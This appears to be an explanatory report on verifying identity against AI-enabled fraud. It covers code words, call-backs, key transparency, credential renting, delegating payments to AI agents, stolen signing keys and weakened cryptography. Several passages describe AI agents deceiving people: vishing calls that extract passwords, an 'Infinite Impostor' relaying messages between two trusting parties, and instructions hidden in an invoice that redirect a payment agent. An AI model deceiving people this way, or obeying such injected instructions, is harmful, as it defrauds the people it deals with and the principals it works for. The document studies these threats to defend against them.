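A code word works because recordings of someone's voice are unlikely to contain it. But people say it aloud, so anyone who overhears it can reuse it, which isn't possible with a signature on a fresh random number. The treasurer and the director should therefore replace their word after each use.

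An impostor can also trick someone into revealing the code word. For example, the impostor could call the director, pretend to be the treasurer, claim there has been a fraud alert and ask for the word "to make sure it's really you". The impostor could then call the treasurer, pretend to be the director and give the word. The director can prevent this by saying the word only on calls the director placed to a known number.

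Guessing becomes a problem when attempts take little effort. If every company picks one secret word at random from a list of 2,000, an AI agent that makes one guess at each of 1,000 companies has a 39% chance of being right at least once. With two random words, the chance falls to about 0.025%. A pet's name would be much easier to guess.

### Two people for one payment

Many companies require two people to approve a large payment. This helps only if the second person makes a separate check instead of relying on the first, as the finance director did at Fideuram.

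Suppose an impostor can deceive any one checker with probability p, and the second approver simply trusts the first with probability r. The fraud succeeds with probability

p × (r + (1 − r) × p)

If an impostor has a 40% chance of deceiving each approver who checks independently, the fraud succeeds 16% of the time when the second approver always does so, 28% when they do so half the time and 40% when they never do. The second approver should therefore make their own call-back before discussing the request with the first. A video meeting with both approvers would let the impostor deceive them together.

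Two-person approval also offers some protection against a dishonest treasurer, which no check of the caller's identity can do.

### What people do under pressure

All these rules depend on someone following them while a persuasive caller objects. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) comes close to testing this. Its 240 participants, recruited online, played a company secretary and answered three calls from AI agents. In one call, the agent posed as someone such as an IT specialist and tried to get a password, a social security number or the chief executive's direct phone number. Participants didn't know the callers were AI.

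Four groups of 60 got increasingly strong instructions. The table leaves out seven people who gave false information or whose calls had a technical fault.

| Instructions | Disclosed the secret | Refused | Deferred the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 | 6 | 6 |
| Don't give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 | 5 | 16 |
| The same, with examples of sensitive information | 23 | 25 | 11 |
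| A stronger warning, saying that phone scammers had already attacked the company | 20 | 25 | 15 |

People who deferred typically offered to transfer the call to a colleague or asked the caller to email the company's general address. Refusals rose fivefold when the instructions listed what to protect, which suggests that a specific rule works better than a general warning. A third of the people given that list still disclosed the secret.

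The participants were protecting invented data, so they may have been less careful than real employees. On the other hand, the agents used a 2023 model and did not imitate anyone the participants knew. The experiment tested warnings, and nobody had told participants to call back on a known number or ask for a code word, so it doesn't show how often people would follow such a rule under pressure.

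People's predictions about whether they would be fooled are not much help either. CREST's *Psychological manipulation* describes an experiment in which an unknown caller persuaded employees to install software by warning that their computers were in danger. In a survey of Dutch academics, nobody expected to fall for this. A company would learn more by placing test calls to its finance staff than by asking them what they would do.

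### Safety numbers

Messaging apps can handle part of the identity check. WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, so only the devices in a conversation hold the private keys needed to read it. But when a treasurer messages a director, the treasurer's phone gets the director's public key from the app company's server. An attacker who controls that server can substitute their own key. They can then read or change each message before encrypting it with the director's real key and passing it on.

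To detect whether someone has substituted a key, both phones compute a short value from the two people's public keys. If a key has been substituted, the values differ. Signal calls this value a safety number. WhatsApp's version has 60 digits and a QR code, according to its owner, Meta (2023). People have to compare the whole number, because an attacker can generate keys until a few digits match. Matching five digits takes no more than about 100,000 tries on average.

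The treasurer and the director can scan each other's codes when they meet. Comparing the codes from a distance is harder, and *DKVE* (2026) cites research that found such checks hard to use. Reading the digits over the phone is also vulnerable to voice cloning, since an impostor could read out whatever number the treasurer expects.

The comparison doesn't scale well either. A group of 100 people has 4,950 pairs to check, and anyone who gets a new phone may have to repeat their comparisons. Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* points out that Signal may warn all of a person's contacts that their safety number has changed, even contacts who never checked it. Most changes are innocent, so people probably learn to ignore the warning. In Apple's system, people compare a code for an account key that signs the keys of all the owner's devices, so the comparison stays valid when the owner buys another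 phone.

### Passkeys

A passkey's trust anchor is an existing account. The customer's device has stored a private key for that account, together with the bank's domain. At each login, the bank sends a new random number, the browser adds the domain it is actually connected to, and the device signs both.

An impostor at bank-example.com therefore gains nothing by forwarding the real bank's random number, because the device has no key for that domain and won't sign. But the customer has to be on the real site when creating the passkey, and the bank may still accept a password or a call to the help desk instead. A passkey normally protects only the login and not later payments.

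### Key transparency

Few people will ever compare safety numbers, so several apps now check keys automatically. The method, key transparency, adapts the public logs used for web certificates. Melara, Blankstein and colleagues (2015), in *CONIKS*, designed an early version for messaging:

1. The provider arranges all users' names and keys in a Merkle tree, as in a certificate log, and regularly signs the top value. Each signed value includes a hash of the previous one.
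2. The director's phone regularly looks up the director's own entry and raises an alarm if it finds an unknown key.
3. The treasurer's phone looks up the director's key and receives a proof that it is in the signed directory.
4. Auditors compare the signed values that different people have received.

A dishonest provider could try to give the treasurer a false key in two ways. If it puts the false key in the common directory, the director's phone will find it. If it shows the treasurer a separate copy of the directory, it has to sign two different values for the same date, and anyone who sees both can prove it cheated. Each value includes the previous one, so the provider would have to keep the two copies separate forever.

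A public list of everyone's contact details would help spammers, so CONIKS hides names from people who don't already know them. Checking requires a phone to download less than 20 kilobytes a day.

CONIKS can't verify that the account alice@foo.com belongs to a person called Alice. It also exposes a false key only after the provider has issued it, so it deters providers that have a reputation to lose.

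| App | Start of key transparency | Who looks for conflicting copies |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 2023 | Cloudflare, and anyone else who checks the published proofs |
| iMessage | 2023 | Users' devices and, at launch, Apple's internal auditors |
| Messenger | November 2025 | Cloudflare |
| Signal | August 2026 | Cloudflare, the security company Trail of Bits and Signal itself |

WhatsApp now offers the check on Android and iPhones. Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025) reports that Messenger adds hundreds of thousands of keys about every two minutes. Cloudflare's *Key Transparency Auditor* lists the rules that prevent a second copy. Versions must be numbered in order, each must have a different top value, and nobody can publish the same version twice.

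Apple relies more on its users' devices, which check the logs and include log hashes in a small share of encrypted messages so that two phones with different copies can detect the mismatch. Apple acknowledged that only outside auditors could detect some inconsistencies, and said it would give details of its plans for public auditing in 2024. Users have to turn the feature on.

Signal's app requires recent signatures from all three auditors. According to Trail of Bits (2026), a malicious server could maintain a separate copy for at most a week before users began to see warnings. As with certificate logs, the warning may come too late to stop a single fraudulent payment. The app checks its owner's entry automatically, but checking a contact takes a tap and requires the contact's phone number (Yen, 2026, *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*). The system also can't detect a takeover of the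 director's whole account.

*Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) proposes having users' contacts compare directories, rather than relying on outside auditors. A user who loses their phone meets one contact in person, and their other contacts accept the new key only when a majority of the user's contacts and contacts' contacts confirm it. In PGP's web of trust, by contrast, one compromised signer can vouch for a false key. Fortress is not ready for use, because it assumes that every user is always online.

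### The Infinite Impostor

In *The End of Trust*, Zafar, Nemecek and Ayday (2026) argue that AI agents will undermine even established relationships. They describe an "Infinite Impostor", an agent that secretly inserts itself between two people who already trust each other. The agent poses as each person to the other, relays their messages, and collects passwords or redirects payments.

Zafar and colleagues conclude from three premises that security systems should check whether an action is safe instead of who is performing it. First, convincing deception used to take so much human work that attackers could aim it at only a few people, but AI agents can now tailor it to thousands at once. Second, an agent that relays messages between two real people doesn't have to earn anyone's trust. Third, AI can fake the signs that people and systems use to recognise each other.

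The first premise fits the New York case, in which the accused allegedly targeted thousands of companies. The paper's main example, a landlord and a prospective tenant on a rental site, supports the second premise less well, because the two are strangers and the agent has no existing relationship to exploit.

The third premise fails for two people who have checked each other's keys. Suppose the treasurer and the director scanned each other's codes last spring and still use the same devices. An agent that intercepts their messages can't read them or write new ones that their phones will accept. If it substitutes its own key, the safety number changes. Zafar and colleagues support their premise by citing the failures of phone codes, identity documents, verified badges and email domains, but none of these is a key that two people exchanged in person.

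The agent could still get around the key by taking over one of the phones, or if the treasurer ignores the warning about a changed number. The easiest way is probably to write from a new account, outside the protected conversation, and say "My phone broke, use this number for now." The old key protects against this only if the treasurer checks any payment request from a new account through the old conversation or in person before acting on it.

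Judging the action also has limits. Zafar and colleagues propose looking for unusual patterns across a whole platform, such as hundreds of similar listings that all stop once someone has paid a deposit. They concede that this gives a defender "little to target" when an agent merely relays genuine messages, as the Infinite Impostor does. They suggest limiting the damage in that case by holding money in escrow, capping the amount per transaction and delaying risky actions.

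Examining the request matters more when the sender is genuine but has been deceived, as at Fideuram. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes an invented video call in which a fake chief executive asks for a confidential transfer, wants to skip the normal approval and refuses to let the employee verify the request. These are warning signs however good the video is, although a real executive in a hurry might do some of these things.

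Delays and caps also inconvenience honest people. The treasurer's company can reduce the inconvenience by applying them mainly to accounts it has never paid before. An impostor usually needs the money to go to such an account, while most routine payments go to suppliers the company already knows.

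## Valid credentials in the hands of someone else or an AI agent

Two people who have checked each other's keys can tell that a message came from the right device, but not who was using it. When the treasurer's laptop accepts the finance director's signature on a payment order, the director may still have been absent, unwilling or unaware. The signature is equally valid in all five of these cases:

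| Case | Example | Does the owner know? | Does the owner agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | The director leaves the phone and its PIN with an assistant | Yes | Yes |
| Selling | Someone takes money to let a stranger use their credential | Yes, but perhaps not what for | Yes |
| Coercion | Someone threatens the director into signing | Yes | No |
| Malware | A hidden program on the phone requests signatures | No | No |
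| Delegation | The director authorises an AI agent to pay invoices | In general, but not of each payment | Yes, within limits |

Many phones keep the private key in a protected chip that never releases it, so malware can't copy the key. But *A-Tag* (Gharib, Burns and Zizi, 2026) points out that malware can still use the chip to sign. Even if the chip requires a fingerprint each time, the malware can show the director one payment and submit another. Coercion is even harder to detect by technical means, because the right person may be doing everything correctly.

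### Selling: what happened in Idena

Idena is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It launched in August 2019 to give each person one vote and an equal share of its rewards. Every one to three weeks, all members worldwide had to solve six picture puzzles at the same time, within two minutes. Bots failed these tests up to May 2022, and few people could solve two sets in time, so almost every account had a different person solving its puzzles.

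That person often didn't control the account. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman's *Compressed to 0* describes how groups of accounts began sending their rewards to the same address at the same time, which suggested that one operator held all their keys. In December 2020 a Russian operator admitted to running such a pool, with more than 500 people who took the tests for pay or found others to take them. Some participants used altered versions of Idena's software that hid their own keys from them.

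Idena made it risky to buy an account outright. It locked 20% of each account's earnings as a stake, and a seller who kept a copy of the key could withdraw the stake after the sale, which also cancelled the account. Pool operators avoided this risk by paying people to come back for every test. The median reward was $14 per round for at most half an hour's work. Median wages were about $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, where some of the pools operated, so an operator could pay the local rate and keep most of the reward.

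By May 2022, 23 entities, under 0.6% of the total, controlled at least about 40% of accounts and the distribution of about 48% of rewards. To reach this figure, Ohlhaver and colleagues examined the 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts and grouped financially linked pools into single entities. All 31 showed signs that someone other than the participants held the keys, such as many accounts transacting at the same time. The evidence is circumstantial, and some participants may have knowingly handed over their keys for convenience. But with so many accounts involved, Ohlhaver and colleagues would have expected some such people to complain publicly about broken agreements, and they found hardly any complaints. Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman hold its currency, so they had little financial reason to exaggerate the problem.

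Idena also illustrates lending and possibly coercion. Small pools, which probably included families sharing the work, held 12% to 15% of accounts. One Egyptian operator posted a video of children taking part, and it is unclear whether anyone paid them or they thought it was a game. No one could tell from the ledger alone whether a participant was willing or exploited.

On-screen warnings to participants had little effect. In March 2021, Idena let operators declare their pools and manage the accounts without holding the keys, but gave each pool only one vote. By May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts had 61% of all accounts but only 2.4% of the votes. This protected the vote well against operators who declared their pools for the savings, but an operator who wanted votes could have kept a pool hidden.

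### Adverts for accounts and stand-ins

RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers the 303 adverts publicly displayed on February 20. Eight of them (2.6%) were for accounts or credentials, at a median price of $13 per worker, compared with $25 across all adverts. One advert offered $12 to $15 for a new Gmail and Google Voice account, with places for up to 100 workers. Another offered $150 for a verified account on a financial platform.

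Four more adverts sought people to act under someone else's professional identity. One offered $60 an hour for a software engineer to attend job interviews and daily meetings in another person's name. A liveness test would not expose this stand-in, because the stand-in is a live person.

These adverts show what buyers offered, not completed sales, because workers had filled only 0.8% of the places. Channels meant for software carried 32.7% of the adverts, but people can use those channels too, so the number of AI buyers is unknown. The study's totals also conflict, with 35 adverts in its categories of abuse but 51 in its test of automatic filters.

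*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) later audited 779 listings from May 31, nearly all on RentAHuman. Of these, 24.4% required workers to use or verify an outside account, and 30.9% required proof of identity. These categories are much broader than Mehta and Deshkumar's, since posting a review from one's own account would count, so the figures don't show that the trade in credentials grew tenfold. Still, a worker who sends identity documents to get a small job may be giving a fraudster what they need for a false enrolment.

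### How a limit per person changes the price

The Clear Human Web, the proposal described earlier, gives each person at most k tokens per period. Its author, Porcelli, accepts that people will rent them out, and that a website can't distinguish a rented token from one that the owner has delegated to a program or lost to a thief. The limit only caps what each seller can offer. If a buyer wants M visitors on one site in one period and each seller charges w, the buyer needs at least M/k sellers and pays

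cost = (M/k, rounded up) × w

The table applies this to 10,000 visitors at $13 per seller, the median price in the account adverts. The first row uses the 600 tokens that one person might need for a month's browsing.

| Tokens per person (k) | Sellers needed | Cost per period |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 17 | $221 |
| 10 | 1,000 | $13,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | $130,000 |

With a limit of one, the buyer has to recruit 10,000 people and pay them again each period, whereas one seller would be enough without a limit. Recruiting that many people also creates many more chances for someone to reveal the scheme. Middlemen would make recruitment easier, since twenty operators as large as the Russian one in Idena could supply all 10,000 people. If the limit applies separately to each site, the buyer can also spread the cost by using the same sellers on many sites.

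Stricter enrolment does little to stop people from renting out genuine credentials. Someone who can rent one for $13 doesn't need a false one, which costs at least $286 by the earlier estimates. People would probably charge more for the use of a state identity than for a new Gmail account, but the rental price still limits how much protection an issuer gains from better document checks.

Porcelli mentions two possible deterrents, neither of which is a standard yet. One design reveals a token's owner if the token is used too many times in the same place. Another lets the buyer steal the seller's secret during the sale, which makes selling risky. That risk should deter people whose secret protects something valuable, but many people in Idena gave up control of their keys for a few dollars.

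### Delegating to an AI agent

People often let an AI agent work inside their own logged-in browser, where the website can't distinguish the agent from the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation, even though the user has agreed to it. It recommends delegation instead, in which the agent's access token identifies both the user and the agent.

Suppose the finance director wants an agent to pay routine invoices through the company's bank:

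1. The agent's software generates its own key pair and sends the director the public key.
2. The director signs a grant containing that public key, the permitted action (paying approved suppliers up to €5,000 each time and €20,000 in total) and an expiry date.
3. For each payment, the agent signs a request with the amount, the receiving account and a fresh random number from the bank.
4. The bank checks the grant with the director's public key and the request with the agent's. It then checks the limits, the expiry date and whether the director has revoked the grant.

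The bank now knows who authorised the agent and which agent key signed the request. The director never shares a private key and can revoke the agent's authority without replacing anything else.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes building delegation to agents on OpenID providers, the existing login services that confirm a user's identity to other websites. The user registers the agent with the provider and issues a delegation token for it. A relying party can then check the user's token and the agent's token through the same provider, which serves as the trust anchor.

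A total limit is harder to enforce than a limit on one payment. If the agent used the same grant at two banks, each could approve €20,000 without knowing about the other payment. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes solving this by reserving the amount against a shared limit before issuing a single-use credential. It also describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user's signed authorisation includes a hash of the transaction's contents, so the agent can't apply it to a different purchase. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes other designs, in which an intermediary keeps the passwords and carries out only permitted operations, so someone who takes over the agent can't steal a reusable password from it.

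These designs can't ensure that the agent does what the director intended. A fraudster could hide instructions in an invoice that cause the agent to pay the wrong account. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that injected instructions can redirect an agent without changing its underlying model. The agent's signature would be genuine, as the Fideuram chairman's order was. The grant would still cap the loss at €20,000, and a list of approved suppliers' account numbers would probably block the payment.

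### Web Bot Auth

A website may also want to know which company's software is visiting. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing a method for this called Web Bot Auth. It published its latest draft on October 29, 2026. An automated program signs each request, and its operator publishes the matching public key in a directory. The website verifies the signature with that key and decides whether to admit the program.

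Web Bot Auth identifies an agent's operator but not the person the agent is working for, because the working group has left identifying that person out of scope. A shop could confirm that a request came from a particular AI company's agent, but it would need a grant like the director's to know which customer the agent was working for.

Web Bot Auth helps honest operators prove who they are, but it doesn't expose dishonest ones, because a fraudster can leave out the signature and have the agent use an ordinary browser. In November 2026, *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* still described verifiable identity for agents as the next problem to solve.

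### Agents that can be copied

Unlike a person, an AI agent can be in many places at once, because its operator can run a thousand copies of it. If the copies share a key, their signatures don't show which copy acted, and if each has its own key, they look like a thousand different agents. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce uniqueness without tying an agent to particular hardware. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker can copy models at negligible cost. A forum that allows one account per agent therefore doesn't effectively limit how many accounts an operator can have, so it should limit accounts per person or company instead.

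*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls this link to a responsible human "thin" identity. It argues that the law will also need "thick" identity, which separates one agent from another, because owners can't fully control their agents. It proposes a type of company, owned by people and run by AI systems, that would need a digital certificate for each legal act. Thin identity is enough for a bank handling the director's invoices, since it shows who authorised the agent.

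Even thin identity becomes difficult when agents delegate to other agents. The director's agent might give a second agent permission to spend €500, and the second might pass part of that permission to a third. The bank would have to verify every grant and check that none exceeded the one before. According to Otsuka and colleagues, OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program access to another, handles a single delegation well, but no deployed standard covers a longer chain. They also cite figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys.

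Agents also lack a widely trusted credential issuer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that they need an equivalent of Let's Encrypt, the free web certificate authority, and says no standards body has taken on the task. It adds that without a central provider, there is no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. Issuers can use short expiry dates instead, but these work less well for an agent that runs for months.

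*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends giving agents non-transferable credentials with a limited scope and lifetime. It also recommends that cloud companies tie each credential to a trusted computing environment, so that a stolen copy won't work elsewhere. This would deal with much of the copying problem, but relying parties would have to trust the cloud company.

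### Signatures that require a live person

For some actions, the relying party may want evidence that a person was present when the device signed. Passkeys can provide weak evidence by recording that someone touched or unlocked the device. A-Tag, a system from the company Aerendir, goes further by requiring a new check of human presence before every signature.

The user holds the phone for about one second while its motion sensors record tiny hand movements caused by the nervous system and muscles. If the software classifies the movements as human, the phone's secure hardware signs a hash of the file, a counter and an identifier for the app. A public log lists the valid keys. The whole process takes 1.1 to 1.4 seconds.

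Gharib and colleagues, who work for Aerendir, cite a false acceptance rate of 0.00015 over 61,000 attempts on Android phones, and no false acceptances in 40,000 attempts on iPhones. A-Tag allows ten requests a minute, so a machine trying all day at the Android rate would get about two signatures. That is a strong barrier to automation if the attempts in those tests resemble a determined attack.

A-Tag doesn't identify the signer, and a signature doesn't show that they read the file, wrote it or signed willingly. A hired worker could sign 600 AI-written files in an hour at the permitted rate. Such labour can be cheap. Porcelli notes that by 2010 people were solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to exclude bots, for as little as $1 per thousand.

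A-Tag's secure hardware protects the key, but ordinary software on the phone decides whether the movements are human and then requests the signature. Gharib and colleagues also make the large assumption that attackers can't alter this software or feed it false sensor data. Malware that could do either would get a valid signature with nobody present.

Face and voice checks are open to the same kind of injection attack. Hand movements may be harder to imitate than a face, but that doesn't help if the attacker can replay a recording directly into the software. One remedy would be a motion sensor that signs its own readings, like the authenticated cameras described for remote enrolment, but an attacker could still hire or threaten someone to hold the phone.

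## Stolen keys and broken algorithms

The damage an attacker can do with a signing key depends on whose key it is and whether the attacker has copied it. An attacker who bribes the finance director's assistant or infects the director's phone can sign only while that access lasts, but one who copies the private key can sign from anywhere until relying parties stop accepting it.

| Stolen key | What the thief can do | Who has to act to repair it |
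|---|---|---|
| A user's, such as the finance director's | Sign as that person | The issuer, by revoking one certificate |
| An issuer's, such as a CA's intermediate key | Certify false keys for anyone the issuer can vouch for | The issuer and everyone who holds its credentials |
| An anchor's, such as a CA's root key | Create false issuers, which can certify false users | Every relying party, by removing the anchor |

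A broken algorithm can do more harm than any of these thefts, because it exposes every key of that type at once.

### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which a thief can use a stolen key. If D is the time until somebody detects the theft, R the time until the revocation reaches relying parties, and L the time left before the credential expires, then

exposure window = the smaller of D + R and L

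Suppose a thief copies a website's private key. The table compares the old maximum certificate lifetime of 398 days with the 47 days planned for 2029.

| Case | 398-day certificate | 47-day certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected theft on the first day | 398 days | 47 days |
| Undetected theft at a random time, on average | 199 days | 23.5 days |
| Theft on the first day, detected after 30 days, with revocation taking 3 more | 33 days | 33 days |

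The shorter lifetime cuts how long a stolen key stays usable by 88% if the theft goes undetected, but it makes no difference in the last case. It matters most when the browser never receives the revocation, and it helps only if the website changes its key at each renewal.

### Storm-0558

In May 2023, a hacking group began using a stolen Microsoft signing key created in 2016 to read other people's email. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558 and believes it is based in China. When someone logs in to a Microsoft account, Microsoft signs a token, a short-lived credential that its mail servers accept in place of a password. The stolen key let the group sign its own tokens, so it didn't need anyone's password or phone.

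Microsoft had meant the key only for consumer accounts, but its business mail servers also accepted it because their developers wrongly assumed that a shared software library checked which accounts a key was for. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, the group got into the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

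State Department staff noticed the intrusion on June 15, 31 days after it began. They had written their own alert and paid Microsoft extra for detailed logs that many other victims lacked. Microsoft blocked the forged tokens from business mail on June 27, so the group could use them for at least 43 days. The block came only 12 days after the intrusion was detected, partly because Microsoft ran both the issuer and the mail servers and didn't have to wait for customers to update anything.

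The true window may have been much longer, because nobody knows when the group stole the key. Microsoft first suggested that the key had leaked through a crash report from April 2021, but later said it had not found a crash report containing the key. If the theft happened then, the group had the key for over two years. Retiring the key in March 2021, as Microsoft had planned, should have prevented this. But Microsoft replaced such keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after a replacement caused a major outage, and its servers went on accepting the old key.

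### The flaw in Estonian identity cards

Estonia's identity cards kept each citizen's private key in a chip that would not release it. In 2017 researchers showed that they could compute some of these private keys from the matching public keys. The flaw, which they called ROCA, was in a software library by the German chipmaker Infineon. The library ran on at least tens of millions of devices worldwide.

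An RSA key pair starts with two secret prime numbers. To find them quickly, Infineon's library used a formula that could produce far fewer primes than it should have. The formula also left a trace in the public key. Dividing the large number in an affected key by 11 always gives a remainder of 1 or 10, while an ordinary key can give any remainder from 1 to 10. A series of such tests identifies an affected key in microseconds.

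Computing the private key behind a 2,048-bit public key, the size used on Estonian cards, took at most 100 years on one processor core and half that on average. An attacker can divide the work among thousands of cores. At an assumed 5 cents per core-hour, computing the average key would cost about $22,000. Most people's cards aren't worth that much to an attacker, but the card of someone who can sign over a company is.

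The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017, but the Estonian authorities learned of it only on August 30. They announced it six days later and closed the public directory of certificates so that attackers couldn't easily collect public keys. They kept the cards working through October's local elections, in which people could vote online. After the researchers published their full method, the government suspended the certificates of about 760,000 cards on the night of November 3.

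The chips could also use elliptic-curve cryptography, a different kind of algorithm, so most cardholders could switch at home or at a police office without getting a new card. The update servers were unreliable at first, and doctors and officials got priority. By the end of March 2018, about 494,000 cards, some 94% of those in regular electronic use, had new certificates. Estonia then revoked the certificates on the rest. The authorities found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. People with Mobile-ID, which keeps the key on a phone's SIM card, could log in and sign throughout.

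### Keeping a signing key out of reach

An issuer can keep its key in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that generates the key, signs with it on request and never exports it. Microsoft has since moved the keys that sign its login tokens into HSMs and automated their replacement. An intruder who takes over a server connected to an HSM may still be able to request signatures, as the intruder at DigiNotar did, but can't copy the key and keep signing after the issuer cuts off access.

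A CA normally keeps its root key in an HSM with no network connection, in a locked room. Several employees must be present to use it, which they do perhaps once or twice a year to sign an intermediate key. If a thief gets the intermediate key, the CA revokes it and uses the root key to certify a new one, so browsers don't need a new trust anchor.

Threshold signing divides a key among several machines so that no machine ever holds all of it. Suppose an issuer splits the private key 7 from the first RSA example into 3 and 4 and gives each part to a different server. To sign the message 4, one server computes 4³, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33, and the other computes 4⁴, which leaves 25. Multiplying 31 by 25 gives 775, which leaves 16, the same signature as before. Real systems use large random parts, and many let any three of five servers sign.

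With threshold signing, an issuer can split its key across five servers so that any three can sign. If an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking into each server independently, the chance of breaking into at least three is about 0.12%. The issuer can also lose two servers and keep working. However, servers with the same software and the same administrator don't fail independently. Threshold signing also doesn't prevent fraudulent enrolment.

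### Anchors that nobody replaces

An anchor is much harder to change once it is in millions of devices. In November 2020 Let's Encrypt warned that about a third of Android phones ran versions too old to include its root certificate. Most would never get an update. Let's Encrypt certificates kept working on these phones only because another CA, whose root the phones accepted, signed Let's Encrypt's root key.

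Devices that check their own software updates use the manufacturer's public key, which is built into the device, sometimes in memory that nobody can rewrite. If an attacker can forge the manufacturer's signature, the device can't distinguish a malicious update from the one that would repair it. The NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, warns that such devices may need costly hardware replacement.

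Old trust anchors get weaker as computers improve. *I’ve factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* (McPherrin, September 2026) describes computing the private key of a CA that the Netscape browser trusted in 1999. The key had only 512 bits, and an ordinary desktop computer took 32 hours to factor it. This harmed nobody, since Netscape had removed the CA in 2002.

Email operators have been slower to drop old keys. From 2006 to 2008, a bug in the Debian operating system limited its encryption software to 32,768 possible keys of each type on a given kind of computer, few enough for an attacker to try them all. *DKIM was introduced at a very unlucky time* (robin, 2026) examines the DKIM keys that the million most popular domains use to sign their mail. Ninety-six domains, including those of a major standards organisation and a government's health department, still published one of the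 guessable keys. Another 18 had published their private key by mistake, and 2,508 keys were shorter than 1,024 bits.

Anyone who knows or computes one of these keys can send mail that passes both DKIM and DMARC, with the organisation's real address in the "From" line. The DKIM standard doesn't require domain owners to replace keys. Because the keys have no expiry date, L in the formula has no limit, and the window for the Debian keys has been open for about 18 years.

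### Forging RSA signatures without the private key

Until this year, cryptographers generally assumed that forging an RSA signature required factoring the large number in the public key. A team including Nadia Heninger of the University of California, San Diego, has now forged 1,024-bit signatures without factoring it. The attacker needs temporary access to a service that signs any number it receives without checking its format.

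A forger can multiply two such raw signatures to get a valid signature on the product of the signed numbers, without ever asking for that signature. With the small key from the first example, the signature on 2 is 29 and the signature on 7 is 28. Multiplying them gives 812, which leaves a remainder of 20 when divided by 33, and 20 is a valid signature on 14. The researchers' method collects many signatures from the service and combines them to sign numbers of the attacker's choice.

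The whole attack took about 1,380 core-years (a core-year is one processor core working for a year), according to TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026). Factoring a key of this size would take an estimated 500,000 to 1 million core-years, at least 360 times as much. Schneier points out in *New Attack Against RSA* (2026) that the theory dates from 2007 and that the new part is the execution, which took over five months.

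Most uses of RSA are safe from this attack because the signer first puts the message's hash into a fixed format, called padding, and the numbers that the attacker wants signed don't fit that format. But a blind-signature issuer signs a number that the user's browser has disguised, so it can't check the format and works much like the raw signing service in the attack. Websites check the format when someone redeems a token, but the attacker can forge a signature on a correctly formatted number.

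This affects systems such as Privacy Pass, which Apple and Cloudflare use to let people prove anonymously that they have passed a check. The researchers estimate that the attack would take about 2⁹⁰ operations against a 2,048-bit key and 2¹¹⁹ against a 4,096-bit key. Both fall short of the 2¹²⁸ that standards agencies recommend. Attacking a 2,048-bit key would still take about 34 million times as much work as the 1,024-bit attack, or some 46 billion core-years if computing time grows in proportion. The researchers expect better hardware and AI tools to reduce these figures.

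Issuers can make the attack harder by limiting how many tokens each person gets and by changing keys often. In the Clear Human Web proposal, an issuer changes its key every epoch. If an epoch lasts a month, an attacker who needs five months to collect and process signatures will finish after the key has expired. An attacker who did manage to forge tokens still couldn't trace old ones to their owners.

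AI has since made 1,024-bit RSA keys easier to attack in other ways. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, reduced the work needed to forge signatures and found a more efficient way to factor keys. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Web CAs stopped using 1,024-bit keys over a decade ago, so these results mainly threaten old equipment and neglected mail servers.

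### The warnings of December 2026

On December 2, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat." The same day, the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* explains that large quantum computers will probably be able to break RSA and many other public-key algorithms used today.

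Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics with the help of the two companies' unreleased models. The companies will not publish their methods. They said the post-quantum standards were unaffected, and they are moving their own systems to those standards by mid-2027 instead of several years from now. In *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, Constantin (2026) quotes the technical chief of Britain's cybersecurity agency, who called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat.

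None of these statements names the weakened algorithms. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He thinks RSA and the 384-bit curve P-384 might be usable in the meantime. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, says he was briefed and advises people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) note that the NSA's guidance doesn't describe any algorithm as broken and suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap.

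If Valsorda is right, the discovery affects much more than the earlier RSA attacks did. STIR/SHAKEN requires a 256-bit curve for signing calls, and most passkeys and many wallets and websites use one too. An attacker who could break such a curve would not need to steal a key or deceive an issuer. However, this is one expert's reading of official advice, and the public can't yet check it. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) cites experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted companies to move quickly.

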